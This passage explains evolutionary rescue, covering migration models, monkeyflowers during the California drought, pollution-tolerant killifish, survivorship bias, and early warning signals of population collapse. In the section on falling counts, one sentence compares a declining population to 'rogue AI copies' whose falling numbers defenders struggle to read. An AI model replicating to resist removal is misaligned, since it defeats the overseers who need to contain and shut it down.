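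Immigrants can rescue a population even if their source has never experienced the stress. In one of the rifampicin experiments described earlier, by Perron and colleagues in 2008, the immigrants came from a population that had never been exposed to the antibiotic. Every population survived when the immigrants at least equalled the number of cells that the researchers transferred after each growth cycle, while populations without immigrants often died out. Large numbers of unexposed cells can include a few resistant mutants, and they also add to the births in which new mutations can occur.

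### Two sites, failing together or in turn

In *Evolutionary Rescue in Structured Populations*, Uecker, Otto and Hermisson (2014) modelled a habitat whose sites deteriorate one after another. Sites that haven't yet deteriorated act as temporary refuges. Every generation, a share m of the offspring at each site joins a common pool of migrants, which spreads evenly over all the sites. With two sites, half of the migrants return to their original site.

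If both sites deteriorate at the same time, migration does not affect the chance of rescue. Both populations decline at the same rate, and a mutant's prospects are the same at either site, so the rescue formula from the yeast section applies to the combined population.

The million individuals in that section's example are now split equally between two sites. As before, the ordinary type declines by 10% per generation after a site deteriorates (r = 0.1), a rescuing mutation occurs once in ten million births (u), and mutants grow at 5% per generation (s = 0.05). These values give a chance of rescue of about 10%, where rescue means that at least one population survives. The chance is also about 10% if the sites deteriorate at different times without migration between them, since each population goes through the same decline on its own schedule.

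Staggering the deterioration matters only when the sites are linked. In the simplest version of the model, the rescuing mutation is lethal in a healthy site, so no mutants exist beforehand. While the second site is still healthy, migrants from it maintain a population of the ordinary type in the first. If K is the capacity of each site, that population settles at

N₁ = K × m(1 − r) / (m(1 − r) + 2r)

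Each of these individuals' offspring has a small chance of being a rescuing mutant. A mutant's line would grow by s per generation if it stayed put, but about m/2 of its members move to the healthy site and die there. Its growth rate is therefore roughly s − m/2, and its chance of establishment about twice that. If c generations pass before the second site deteriorates, the expected number of additional established lines is

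2 × u × c × (s − m/2) × N₁

or zero if m is greater than 2s. Adding these to the lines expected from the two declines gives the chances in the table, with a gap of 1,000 generations between the two events.

| Share of offspring joining the migrant pool (m) | Ordinary individuals living in the first site | Chance that a mutant there establishes | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
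| 1% | 21,500 | 9% | 25% |
| 2% | 41,300 | 8% | 35% |
| 5% | 91,800 | 5% | 43% |
| 8% | 132,400 | 2% | 31% |
| 10% | 155,200 | 0% | 10% |

At 5% migration, the first site adds about 92 million births before the second one deteriorates, compared with about 10 million during the two declines. At 10%, it adds even more births, but any mutant line loses members to the healthy site as fast as it grows.

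Uecker and colleagues found that the best migration rate in this range is about equal to s, the mutant's growth rate. The length of the gap matters most near that rate. Shortening the gap from 1,000 generations to 100 lowers the chance of rescue at 5% migration from 43% to about 14%.

The model also suggests why dispersal might have had little effect in the last stage of the yeast experiment. Every well became lethal at once, so there was no refuge that could keep sending migrants to the others. Dispersal could still have helped by spreading resistant types before the jump.

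### Why a harsher change can make rescue more likely

If mutants can survive in healthy sites, very high migration can make rescue likely again. Suppose one of two sites has deteriorated and all offspring join the migrant pool. Mutants still grow at 5% per generation in the deteriorated site, and they are only 1% less fit than the ordinary type in the healthy one.

The healthy site holds K individuals and fills up every generation. Because many ordinary individuals die in the deteriorated site, fewer parents compete to fill those K places, so each parent's offspring take a larger share. If the ordinary type declines by 10% per generation in the deteriorated site, the mutant's overall growth rate is about 7%. If the ordinary type declines by 50%, the same mutant grows at about 27%.

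A harsher environment also leaves fewer ordinary individuals to produce mutants. In this example, the combined population before the second site deteriorates is about 1.8 times K with the milder decline and 1.3 times K with the harsher one. Uecker and colleagues found cases where these opposing effects made rescue least likely at an intermediate severity. This is another form of the dosage dilemma from the antibiotic section, but it can arise here even when crowding doesn't affect mutants in the deteriorated site.

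### How migration can prevent adaptation

Migration can stop a population from adapting to local conditions. Suppose that a site's average trait has moved three standard deviations towards its new optimum, and selection moves it another 0.1 per generation. If 5% of the parents in each generation are newcomers that still have the old average, they pull the trait back by 0.15, so the population becomes less adapted despite selection. At 1%, they pull it back by only 0.03, so the population keeps adapting.

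Bell considers swamping unlikely under severe stress unless dispersal is very high, because selection removes unadapted newcomers faster than modest dispersal brings them in. The risk is greater when stress is milder or the sites favour very different traits. Later simulations with two habitats suggested that gene flow improved survival only when the habitats favoured fairly similar traits. Kopp and Matuszewski report a similar pattern for traits that depend on many genes, with population growth highest at intermediate dispersal rates.

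Newcomers can do harm by using up food or space, even if they never breed with the locals. This is why fast deterioration can sometimes favour rescue, as the previous section mentioned. Uecker and colleagues give a numerical example with two fully mixed sites. In a deteriorated site, the ordinary type leaves half as many surviving offspring as it needs to replace itself, while mutants would increase by 41% per generation without crowding. While the second site is healthy, mutants across both sites increase by about 17% per generation under moderate crowding, but decrease by about 10% when crowding is twice as strong.

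In the second case, a long delay is worse for the population than having both sites deteriorate at once. Before either site deteriorates, mutants are only 1% less fit than the ordinary type, so a fair number can persist. During the delay, mutants decline much faster, and there are fewer ordinary individuals to produce new ones. By the time the second site deteriorates, there are fewer mutants than at the start. But when crowding doesn't affect mutants in the deteriorated site, Uecker and colleagues found that slow change was always at least as good as fast change.

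Migration can also shrink the refuge's population. The model leaves this out by assuming that healthy sites refill every generation, which is reasonable for organisms with very many offspring. In a species that breeds more slowly, each member might leave 1.2 surviving offspring. If 10% of the offspring move to a site where they will die, 1.08 per parent remain and the refuge's population still grows. If 20% leave, only 0.96 remain, and the population shrinks even though conditions in the refuge are good.

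The direction of movement therefore matters as well as the amount. In later models where migrants could choose their destination, rescue was generally most likely when they preferred sites that had already deteriorated. Mutants then spent less time where they were at a disadvantage, and the ordinary type kept reproducing where a mutation could be useful.

### Rescue of a whole community

Low-Décarie and colleagues extended the yeast design to many species in 2015. As Bell describes, they took microbial communities from soils and sediments and grew them on plates with crossed gradients of glucose (six concentrations from 0 to 5 grams per litre) and the herbicide dalapon (ten concentrations from 0 to 1.5 grams per litre). They compared plates with and without dispersal, and used three levels of dilution to vary how many species each community started with.

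After several growth cycles, the researchers moved every community to 0.65 grams of dalapon per litre, which was lethal to the original community. Communities were more likely to recover if they had started with greater diversity, had previously experienced intermediate levels of herbicide or had exchanged migrants. Severe stress initially wiped out every species, so the researchers concluded that recovery involved adaptation, not just hardy species replacing sensitive ones.

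A community can recover in this sense even if most of its species disappear. Bell points out that two similar species are together as likely to produce a resistant variant as one species with their combined abundance. If the variant arises in only one of them, the other dies out. Dispersal may therefore preserve a functioning community even if a given species in it dies out.

### When cutting links helps a population

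Cutting links can lower or raise survival, depending on what the migrants do at their destination. In the two-site example with 5% migration, cutting the link before the first site deteriorates reduces the chance of rescue from 43% to 10%. Migrants help in this example because they keep producing mutations and don't compete with the mutants. Cutting the link also prevents a rescued population from recolonising the other site.

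With strong crowding and full mixing, however, isolating the sites makes rescue more likely than leaving them connected through a long, staggered decline. Isolated sites have the same chance of rescue as sites that deteriorate together. Isolation also helps a refuge that is losing offspring faster than it can replace them. But if the refuge will eventually deteriorate too, isolation only delays extinction unless its population can adapt.

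For anyone trying to eliminate a population, the timing and evenness of the pressure may matter more than the connections between sites. Removing every refuge at once denies the population the advantage it gets from staggered deterioration, whatever the migration rate. *Effect of stressors on the carrying capacity of spatially distributed metapopulations* gives a separate reason for even pressure. It proves that if a stressor raises deaths or reduces growth and yield, spreading a fixed amount evenly leaves a smaller total population than concentrating it in some places. Yeast exposed to the antibiotic cycloheximide behaved as predicted. The result concerns population size rather than adaptation, so even pressure could still fail if resistant types were already present at many sites.

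## Killifish and monkeyflowers: rescue in wild populations

In the yeast experiments, researchers knew that the final salt concentration killed unadapted cells. A wild population that shrinks and then recovers may have adapted, but better weather or the arrival of migrants can produce the same U-shaped curve in population size.

Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, in *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, a preprint from October 2024, set out three things that researchers must show to demonstrate rescue in the wild:

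1. A change in the environment made the population shrink.
2. The population evolved rapidly while it was shrinking.
3. That evolution caused the population to recover.

To show all three, researchers need counts and DNA samples from the same populations, starting before the decline, but they rarely know which populations are about to collapse.

According to Anstett and colleagues, the best earlier evidence from outside the laboratory came from weeds that resist herbicides, Tasmanian devils that resist a contagious cancer and killifish that tolerate pollution. In each case, a single new threat caused very strong selection. Climate change is more complicated because it affects several conditions at once and its extremes come and go.

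### Monkeyflowers in the California drought

The scarlet monkeyflower is a perennial herb that grows beside streams from Baja California to southern Oregon. Amy Angert and Seema Sheth began tracking its populations in 2010. Two years later, California entered its most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years. Cornell's press release, *Rapid evolution can ‘rescue’ species from climate change* (2026), explains that the researchers had seeds in storage from before the drought.

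The team surveyed 19 populations every year until 2018, recording plant survival, growth, seed production and the number of new seedlings. They used these records to estimate each population's annual growth rate, where 1 means the population just replaces itself. During the drought, 15 of the 19 populations were on course to decline. Growth rates were lowest where winter rain and snow were furthest below normal. Some populations shrank by up to 90% from their peak, according to Prisco in *A wildflower in California reveals a newly documented evolutionary process*.

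To look for evolution, Anstett and colleagues first sequenced the genomes of 347 plants from 55 populations, all collected before the drought. They found about 2.2 million places where the plants' DNA differed by a single letter. Using nine measures of temperature, rainfall and dryness, they then identified 605 variants whose frequency varied with the local climate. A variant that is common in hot, dry places has probably helped plants survive there, or lies close to one that has. It may therefore help plants elsewhere during a drought.

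To see whether these variants spread as the drought continued, the researchers sequenced 401 more plants from 11 populations, sampled between 2010 and 2016. They followed the 374 variants with the clearest relationship to climate. For each one, they estimated a slope, S, that measures how fast the dry-climate version became more common. If a version starts at 20%, an S of 0.2 per year raises it to about 45% in six years, and an S of 0.5 raises it to about 83%.

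These estimates are noisy, because 401 plants are only about five per population per year. The populations were also small, so drift could have changed the frequencies of their variants at random. Anstett and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with randomly chosen variants that had no link to climate. Drift and sampling error affect those variants too, but selection for drought tolerance should not affect them.

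In three of the 11 populations, the dry-climate versions spread more than chance could easily explain. These populations were in southern California and the southern Sierra Nevada, where the drought was consistently severe. In four of the seven central and northern populations, the typical dry-climate version became less common.

Anstett and colleagues suggest this is because plants can survive drought in different ways. They can flower early and set seed before the water runs out, or grow slowly and save water. A variant that helps with one strategy may be harmful in a place that favours the other.

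The plants' traits fit the second strategy better. In *A resurrection study reveals limited evolution of phenology*, Vtipil and Sheth (2020) grew plants under the same conditions from seeds collected before and after the drought. The later generation did not flower earlier, contrary to their prediction. UBC Science's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026) reports that descendants from the fastest-evolving populations lost less water from their leaves during photosynthesis. Researchers have not yet identified the genes responsible.

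### Which monkeyflower populations recovered

After the drought, 14 of the 19 populations had average growth rates above 1. Some of the others kept declining, and three disappeared from the monitored sites. In LAist's *This little red California flower rapidly evolved to save itself from drought*, Angert says that one of the three has still not returned. A population that reappears has usually regrown from buried seeds or nearby plants, so its return is not in itself a sign of adaptation.

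Anstett and colleagues tested several possible predictors of growth after the drought. The P value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the measured one if none existed.

| Predictor | Share of the variation in growth it accounts for | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution towards dry-climate variants during the drought | 46% | 0.019 |
| Diversity at climate-linked variants before the drought | 12% | 0.093 |
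| The same, without three outlying populations | 82% | Below 0.0001 |
| Diversity across the whole genome before the drought | Below 1% | 0.80 |

The first result is the main evidence that evolution helped the populations recover. It is based on only ten populations, the ones with both suitable growth records and DNA from several years, but removing two outliers did not change it.

The evidence that pre-drought variation predicted recovery is weaker, because it depends on leaving out three populations that had produced unusually large numbers of seedlings. Excluding them may be justified, since the growth estimates are very sensitive to seedling numbers, but a relationship that rises from 12% to 82% when three points are removed needs confirmation in other populations. Daniel Anstett nevertheless calls pre-drought variation a "crystal ball" in Cornell's press release.

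Southern populations had less diversity at the climate-linked variants than northern ones, yet three of the four southernmost evolved towards the dry-climate versions. Diversity alone doesn't explain this, since it would have led to faster evolution in the north. A better explanation may be that the drought was harsher in the south, or that the dry-climate versions were more useful there.

Conservationists often use whole-genome diversity as a general measure of a population's ability to adapt, but here it did not predict which populations would recover. Anstett and colleagues still recommend measuring it alongside climate-linked diversity, because a population may face threats other than drought.

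### Would they have died out without evolving?

Rain returned before most of the recovery took place. Suppose a four-year drought cuts a population of 1,000 plants by 90%, to 100. If the drought continued at the same severity, only about one plant would remain after another eight years. If it ended after the first four years, the 100 survivors might recover without any genetic change.

If better weather explained the recovery, the populations that got the wettest and coolest conditions afterwards should have grown fastest, but Anstett and colleagues found that they did not. The populations that had declined most did not grow fastest either, so the recovery was not simply a result of less crowding.

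These checks make it less likely that weather or crowding explains why some populations recovered better than others. But the drought ended for all of them, and comparing them can't show how much that helped them all. Only three populations had a clear shift towards dry-climate variants, so at least some of the 14 growing populations recovered without one.

Cause and effect could also be partly reversed, with some populations evolving quickly because they were already reproducing well. Producing many seedlings raises a population's growth rate and replaces its older plants sooner, which lets the population evolve faster.

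The study therefore gives good evidence that evolution affected how well populations recovered, but weaker evidence that they would have died out without evolving. *Science* published the final paper in March 2026. Its title, according to UBC Zoology's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026), is *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*, which fits this reading and omits the preprint's phrase "evolutionary rescue".

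Other scientists have responded favourably. Prisco quotes several who were not involved, including the ecologist Diane Campbell, who calls the evidence "exceptionally strong". Jeff Diez, another ecologist, found it sobering that documenting rescue in one species took such extraordinary effort. Mark Urban and Laurinne Balstad, who wrote a commentary in *Science*, see the next challenge as identifying when evolutionary rescue is possible, according to Roby (2026) in *Some of California's wildflowers are evolving rapidly to survive*. They also suggest that conservationists could use genetic diversity to help decide where to spend limited funds, according to a Washington Post extract in Slashdot's *How a Species Evolved Fast Enough to Save Itself from Extinction*.

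The surviving populations may not be safer in the next drought. Anstett and colleagues point out that strong selection can use up genetic variation and that southern plants may be close to their physiological limits. They are studying seeds collected between 2017 and 2025 to find out whether the changes help or harm the plants in later conditions.

### Killifish in poisoned estuaries

Unadapted Atlantic killifish, by contrast, would almost certainly die in the most polluted places where the species lives, but much less is known about how its numbers changed.

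Killifish are small fish that live in salt marshes along the Atlantic coast of North America and rarely move far. Whitehead, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *When evolution is the solution to pollution*, describe four heavily polluted sites where they are abundant:

| Site | Main pollutants |
|---|---|
| New Bedford Harbor, Massachusetts | PCBs, a family of persistent industrial chemicals |
| Bridgeport, Connecticut | A mixture including PCBs |
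| Newark, New Jersey | Dioxins |
| Elizabeth River, Virginia | Hydrocarbons from creosote, a wood preservative |

Factories discharged waste into New Bedford Harbor from the 1940s to the 1970s. Twenty years later, killifish there still had about 135 times as much PCB in their livers as fish from a cleaner site nearby.

Researchers tested whether the fish had inherited their tolerance by breeding them in clean water and exposing their young to a highly toxic PCB. The lethal concentration was between 576 and more than 8,333 times higher for fish from the polluted sites than for fish from relatively clean ones. In three of the four populations, the second generation bred in the laboratory was about as tolerant as the first. In the Bridgeport fish, tolerance declined between the two generations, so part of the first generation's tolerance may have been a temporary effect of its parents' exposure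 to pollution.

### One pathway, several mutations

Many of these pollutants cause harm through a protein called the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, or AHR. When they bind to it in an embryo, it changes the activity of many genes and disrupts development. The heart may form as a thin tube that can hardly pump blood, and the embryo dies.

In *The genomic landscape of rapid repeated evolutionary adaptation to toxic pollution* (2016), Reid, Proestou and colleagues sequenced 384 killifish from the four polluted sites and four cleaner sites nearby. They looked for parts of the genome where the tolerant fish differed unusually strongly from their neighbours. Only 0.5% of these regions were shared by all the tolerant populations, but the shared regions included those with the strongest signs of selection, which contained genes from the AHR pathway.

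The researchers also exposed embryos to a PCB and measured gene activity. Seventy genes became more active in fish from clean sites but not in tolerant fish, and AHR controls many of them. Tolerant fish do respond at doses 100 to 1,000 times higher, according to Whitehead and colleagues, so evolution has made the pathway much less sensitive without disabling it.

The populations reached this result through different mutations. Three of the four have deletions that remove parts of two AHR genes. In the Elizabeth River, 81% of the gene copies have such a deletion, while Reid and colleagues found none in the neighbouring clean population. The tolerant northern fish also have extra copies of another gene in the pathway, up to eight in some individuals. Since AHR normally switches this gene on, the extra copies may make up for the weaker signal.

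AHR also interacts with hormones, the immune system and the response to low oxygen, so making it less sensitive probably has harmful side effects. Reid and colleagues found signs of selection on genes in some of those systems too, and suggest that later mutations repaired side effects of the first ones. *Independently evolved pollution resistance in four killifish populations* (Miller, Clark and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the resistance to a few variants of large effect, which would fit this explanation. Those few mutations could have kept the fish alive while many others with smaller effects restored their health.

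### The advantage of a large, diverse population

Some of the useful variants also occur in fish from clean sites. Reid and colleagues conclude that much of the adaptation came from standing variation. Killifish are among the most genetically diverse vertebrates known. In their most diverse populations, two randomly chosen copies of the genome differ at about 16 letters in every 1,000.

This diversity reflects the size of the population. In a stable population, the expected diversity is

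diversity = 4 × effective size × mutation rate

With a diversity of 0.016 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per letter, the effective population size is about 400,000, large enough to hold many copies of even a rare variant.

Killifish at moderately polluted sites also tolerate pollution better than those at clean sites. The fish at the worst sites may therefore have adapted in steps as pollution accumulated, like the bacteria under a slowly rising antibiotic dose.

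The killifish evidence is weakest on the first part of the test. Fish from polluted sites have less genetic diversity than their neighbours, which suggests that their populations shrank. But the lower diversity doesn't establish when the populations shrank, by how much, or whether they recovered because of the AHR mutations.

### Tolerance from another species

The Gulf killifish, a related species, has also evolved tolerance to pollution. *Evolutionary responses of marine organisms to urbanized seascapes* describes evidence that some of the genetic variants responsible may have come from Atlantic killifish through interbreeding. Oziolor and colleagues argued this in a 2019 paper in *Science*, calling it evolutionary rescue through "adaptive introgression".

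Introgression begins when two species produce fertile hybrids. A first-generation hybrid gets half its genome from each species. If its descendants keep mating with Gulf killifish, the share from Atlantic killifish halves every generation, to about 1.6% after five more generations. An Atlantic variant that protects against lethal pollution can escape this dilution because the fish that inherit it are much more likely to survive.

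A population that lacks a useful variant and is too small to produce it by mutation can therefore still get it from a relative. Such a case is both genetic and evolutionary rescue. Researchers who measure only a population's own genetic variation may underestimate its chances of survival.

### Tasmanian devils and the missing third step

Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious cancer, and in 2016 Epstein and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that the devils were evolving rapidly in response. The deadly disease and the genetic change satisfy much of the three-part test, but Anstett and colleagues consider the link between the devils' genes and their population size indirect.

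A population may also persist through an epidemic because the disease spreads more slowly once its hosts become scarce, or because the tumour evolves to be less deadly. To demonstrate rescue, researchers would have to show that devils with the resistant variants leave enough surviving offspring to replace themselves despite the cancer, and that devils without those variants do not.

Evolution can also help a population but come too late to save it. The Conversation's *Lizards, fish and other species are evolving with climate change* describes research in which small fish and copepods (tiny crustaceans) adapted to the first couple of degrees of warming but soon died out with further warming. A population that adapts may still shrink enough in the process to enter an extinction vortex.

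### Survivorship bias

Extinct populations leave little to study, so the known cases of rescue make it look more likely than it is. Suppose pollution reaches lethal levels in the habitats of 1,000 fish populations, each with a 5% chance of rescue. Decades later, a biologist who samples the fish still living there will find about 50 populations, all adapted. The other 950 or so will be missing from the sample, and some may have left no record.

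The killifish research began in much this way. Whitehead and colleagues explain that scientists studied these fish intensively because they were thriving where nobody expected them to survive. New Bedford Harbor has fewer species than is normal for such an estuary, and the missing species are part of the evidence about how often adaptation succeeds.

Whitehead and colleagues do not expect most species to adapt fast enough to survive pollution. They point out that the species people try to kill with chemicals tend to evolve resistance, while the species people want to keep tend to decline. Insects, weeds and bacteria have large populations and short generations, unlike most vertebrates. Pesticides also usually attack one specific target, so one or two mutations may be enough to resist them. Industrial waste can harm several organs in different ways, so surviving it may take more. If survival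 requires three independent variants, each carried by one animal in 100, only one animal in a million carries all three.

Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing populations before the change and reporting what happens to all of them. Angert and Sheth did this by accident in the monkeyflower study, because they chose their sites two years before the drought. Their surveys include the populations that vanished as well as those that recovered. The genetic analysis is more prone to the bias, since researchers can't collect later leaf samples from a population that has died out.

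Evolutionary rescue could seem rarer than it is if some cases go unnoticed. Whitehead and colleagues found that killifish tolerance was related to pollution across dozens of sites, including many that were not exceptionally contaminated, and they suspect that pollution drives evolution far more widely than people assume. But a population at a mildly polluted site might have survived without adapting, so its adaptation may not count as rescue. To estimate how often rescue succeeds, researchers would also need to know how many populations faced extinction and failed to adapt.

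## Water fleas and yeast near collapse: warning signals and adaptation

Researchers could follow failed rescues as well as successful ones if they knew in advance which populations were close to collapse. One possible clue is how quickly a population recovers from small shocks, such as a cold week or a brief food shortage. A tipping point is the level of stress beyond which a population can no longer sustain itself. As stress approaches that level, the population usually takes longer to return to its normal size after each shock. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

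### How slow recovery shows up in the counts

A one-line model is enough to show the effect:

next deviation = a × current deviation + new shock

The deviation is how far the population is above or below its normal size, and a is the share of that deviation left a day later. If a is 0.5, a population that has shrunk makes up half of the remaining loss each day. At the tipping point, a reaches 1 and the population no longer recovers.

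If the shocks are random, the typical deviation equals the typical shock divided by √(1 − a²). The correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's equals a.

| | Fast recovery (a = 0.5) | Slow recovery (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss remaining five days after a shock kills 100 individuals | 3 | 59 |
| Typical deviation, if the typical shock is 10 individuals | 11.5 | 22.9 |
| Correlation between one day and the next | 0.5 | 0.9 |
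| Time for the correlation to fall to about a third | 1.4 days | 9.5 days |

Both populations receive the same shocks. The slower one is still recovering from one shock when the next arrives, so it fluctuates more and its size today is more like its size yesterday. The last row of the table gives the autocorrelation time. The method's main attraction is that researchers can look for these changes without knowing the equations that govern a population's growth.

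### Starving water fleas

In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) looked for such changes in laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They gradually reduced the food of some populations and kept it constant for others. According to the University of Georgia's *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, the starved populations reached their tipping point after about 300 days, and the last of them died out on day 416. The populations with constant food survived.

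Four statistical indicators showed evidence of the tipping point up to 110 days (about eight generations) before it arrived. Combining indicators into an index improved the predictions. But Drake and Griffen found that the signals were less useful without well-fed populations for comparison, because the starved populations' numbers had already been changing before the food ran short. Threatened wild populations rarely have a comparable healthy population, and Drake warned that the real world is "a lot 'noisier' than the lab".

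The water fleas probably also had a gentler kind of tipping point, where a population shrinks smoothly towards zero. Other populations collapse suddenly from a substantial size, and a small improvement in conditions can't bring them back.

### Yeast that need neighbours

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, studied a sudden collapse of this kind in baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell also feeds on sugar that its neighbours release. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse because too few others are around.

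Every day, the researchers transferred a small fraction of each culture into fresh food and discarded the rest. A dilution factor of 750 means one cell in 750 was transferred, so raising the factor acts like raising the death rate. At a factor of 250, every population settled at a stable density. From 500 to about 1,600, a population survived only if it started above a critical density. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met, and beyond that point every population collapsed. A later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018), put the tipping point at a factor of about 1,505.

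Dai and colleagues tracked at least 46 populations for five days at each of several dilution factors. The coefficient of variation (the typical fluctuation divided by the average density) rose more than fourfold as the populations approached the tipping point. The increase became substantial at a dilution factor of around 1,000. Above 1,200, the autocorrelation time rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, showed no consistent change, although earlier work had proposed it as a signal.

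In a separate test, the researchers added 30 grams of salt per litre for one day to populations at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750 and 825. Those at the lower factors recovered, while those at the higher ones died out. Some populations were therefore too fragile to survive a severe shock at factors below 1,000, before their fluctuations had clearly grown.

Dozens of identical populations make such signals much easier to measure. With a single population and an autocorrelation time of a week, a month of daily counts contains only about four independent fluctuations. As the population nears its tipping point, researchers have to watch it for longer but have less time to do so. In a commentary on the experiment, Kardar (2013) adds that laboratory yeast isn't exposed to the changing weather and the many other species that affect wild populations.

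In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) then made conditions worsen continuously. They raised the dilution factor from 500 by 10% a day in one treatment and cut the sucrose by 20% a day in another. Under rising dilution, both indicators increased at least three days before the tipping point. The signals were weaker under falling sucrose. Only the coefficient of variation had a statistically significant upward trend in either treatment.

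They explain the difference by distinguishing how fast a population recovers from small shocks, which determines the warning signals, from the largest loss it can survive, which is its safety margin. For the same loss of safety margin, higher dilution reduced the recovery rate more than lower sucrose did. When several conditions change together, a population can even recover faster while its safety margin shrinks, and the usual warning signals are then falsely reassuring.

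### When the tipping point moves

Adaptation complicates the signals further because evolution can change how much stress a population can withstand. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) models a population with an Allee effect whose birth rate depends on how well its average trait suits the environment. In the model, stress rises steadily from zero to a final level and stays there.

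| Final stress | Population without heritable variation | Population with heritable variation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.95 | Survives | Survives |
| 1.95 to 2.2 | Collapses | Survives a slow rise but may collapse in a fast one |
| Above 2.2 | Collapses | Collapses |

The evolving population survives if stress takes 100 days to rise to its final level of 2, but collapses if it takes 50. The population's tipping point depends on its current average trait. As the trait evolves, the tipping point can rise to 2.2, but stress that increases too quickly passes it before the trait has evolved far enough. The population can therefore collapse even if stress never reaches 2.2, though more heritable variation makes this less likely.

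In a version of the model where adaptation reduces survival less, some collapses are temporary. The population falls almost to nothing, continues to evolve and then recovers, although conditions haven't improved. This recovery depends on the model's assumption that a population can become extremely small without dying out. Chaparro-Pedraza acknowledges that an extinct population can't evolve, and that immigrants could replace it only if their traits suited the environment better. Nobody had yet documented a collapse caused by the speed of change in a natural ecosystem.

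### False alarms and hidden stress

The worked example from the section on warming climates shows how adaptation can disturb the warning signals. In a simple model of crowding, a population near its normal size recovers from small shocks at the same rate it would grow if uncrowded. In the example, that rate is 0.5 − lag² / 50 per generation.

Suppose the optimum suddenly jumps by 4 standard deviations. The population's recovery rate drops from 0.5 to 0.18, and the share of a deviation that remains after one generation rises from 61% to 84%. Its fluctuations grow by about 45% relative to its size. These changes would justify an alarm because the population is now fragile, but it evolves and avoids collapse. After about 58 generations, its lag behind the optimum has halved and its recovery rate is back to 0.42.

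Now suppose the optimum moves steadily at 0.03 standard deviations per generation. The lag settles at 2.5 and the recovery rate at 0.375. The fluctuations then stay the same however far the optimum moves, as long as the population keeps its genetic variance. If the variance runs out, the lag grows again and reaches the fatal value of 5 about 83 generations later. The warning signals return as the lag grows, but the population can no longer evolve in response. Plasticity can hide stress in the same way until it reaches its limit.

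A long record of steady counts could therefore come from a population under no stress or from one that is using up its capacity to adapt. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how fast the trait is changing and how much heritable variation is left.

### What a falling count leaves open

A falling count is just as ambiguous, because a population on its way to extinction looks like one in the first half of a U-shaped recovery. Suppose two populations start with 10,000 members each, and their nonresistant members decline by 10% per generation. One population has no resistant members, while the other has ten, whose numbers grow by 5% per generation on average. After 20 generations, the first population has about 1,216 members and the second about 1,241. Few field surveys could detect that difference. Defenders who see the number of rogue AI copies fall would have the same problem.

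Researchers can detect the resistant type much more easily if they know what to look for. Its share of the second population has risen from 0.1% to about 2.1%, so a random sample of 200 individuals has a 99% chance of including at least one that is resistant.

But a rising share does not guarantee rescue. In the opening section's harsh environment, the tougher type took over a population that was still dying out. Researchers can check for this by multiplying the type's share by the total count, which gives the number of tougher individuals. If that number keeps rising, the type can sustain the population.

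Even the end of the decline can be hard to interpret. Chevin and Bridle point out that a population can adapt and still settle at a smaller size than before if the new environment has limits that its existing genetic variants can't overcome.

### Signals in bodies and behaviour

Changes in individuals may appear before changes in population size. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, cut the food supply of *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, and recorded its body size as well as its abundance. Body size and abundance together predicted collapse more accurately than abundance alone.

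In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) followed another single-celled organism, *Paramecium caudatum*, in much finer detail. A robotic camera filmed 30 small populations every three hours. The researchers gave ten populations more copper each day for ten days, put predatory flatworms into another ten and left the other ten alone.

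In the polluted populations, the cells first swam more slowly and then became shorter. The standard warning signals then appeared in the population counts, and after that the counts fell. One of the two statistical methods detected the change in speed one generation before the standard signals and two generations before the decline. A generation lasts about 23 hours in this species, so the extra warning was a day or two. The populations with predators did not follow this sequence.

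Two populations with predators did not collapse, and Cerini and colleagues excluded them to avoid confusing changes that precede collapse with changes due to adaptation. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a conservationist doesn't know in advance which populations will survive. Smaller bodies could mean that the animals are starving, or that selection favours small ones. To predict rescue, researchers would need to know which trait values allow the population to grow under the new conditions, and whether the change is heritable.

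### Alarms without collapse, and collapse without alarms

Studies that examine only systems known to have collapsed can't measure how often warning signals appear in safe ones. Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, used data from an experiment with eight *Daphnia* populations and a parasite that can't spread in cold water. Four populations stayed at 10 °C as a comparison group, while the other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and crossed the epidemic threshold on day 60.

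At that threshold, each infection causes one new infection on average, which corresponds to an absolute fitness of 1 for the parasite, approached from below. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues tested ten indicators and found that warning signals were nearly as likely in the cold populations as in the warming ones. Removing long-term trends from the data, a common preparatory step, reversed the direction of some signals. Eight populations sampled every three days provide limited data, but many wild populations have worse records.

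False alarms matter most when collapse is rare. If 5 of 100 populations are near collapse, and a warning signal appears in 4 of those 5 and in 30% of the others, only about one signal in eight comes from a population near collapse. Adaptation would save some of the four populations correctly flagged.

Some apparent successes may also come from including data from the shift itself. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (2025) points out that a sudden shift raises both variance and autocorrelation. In a series of counts such as 100, 100, 100, 20, 20, 20, the values vary widely and most match the one before, although nothing in the series shows slow recovery. Researchers who don't stop the calculation before the shift can mistake the collapse for an early warning.

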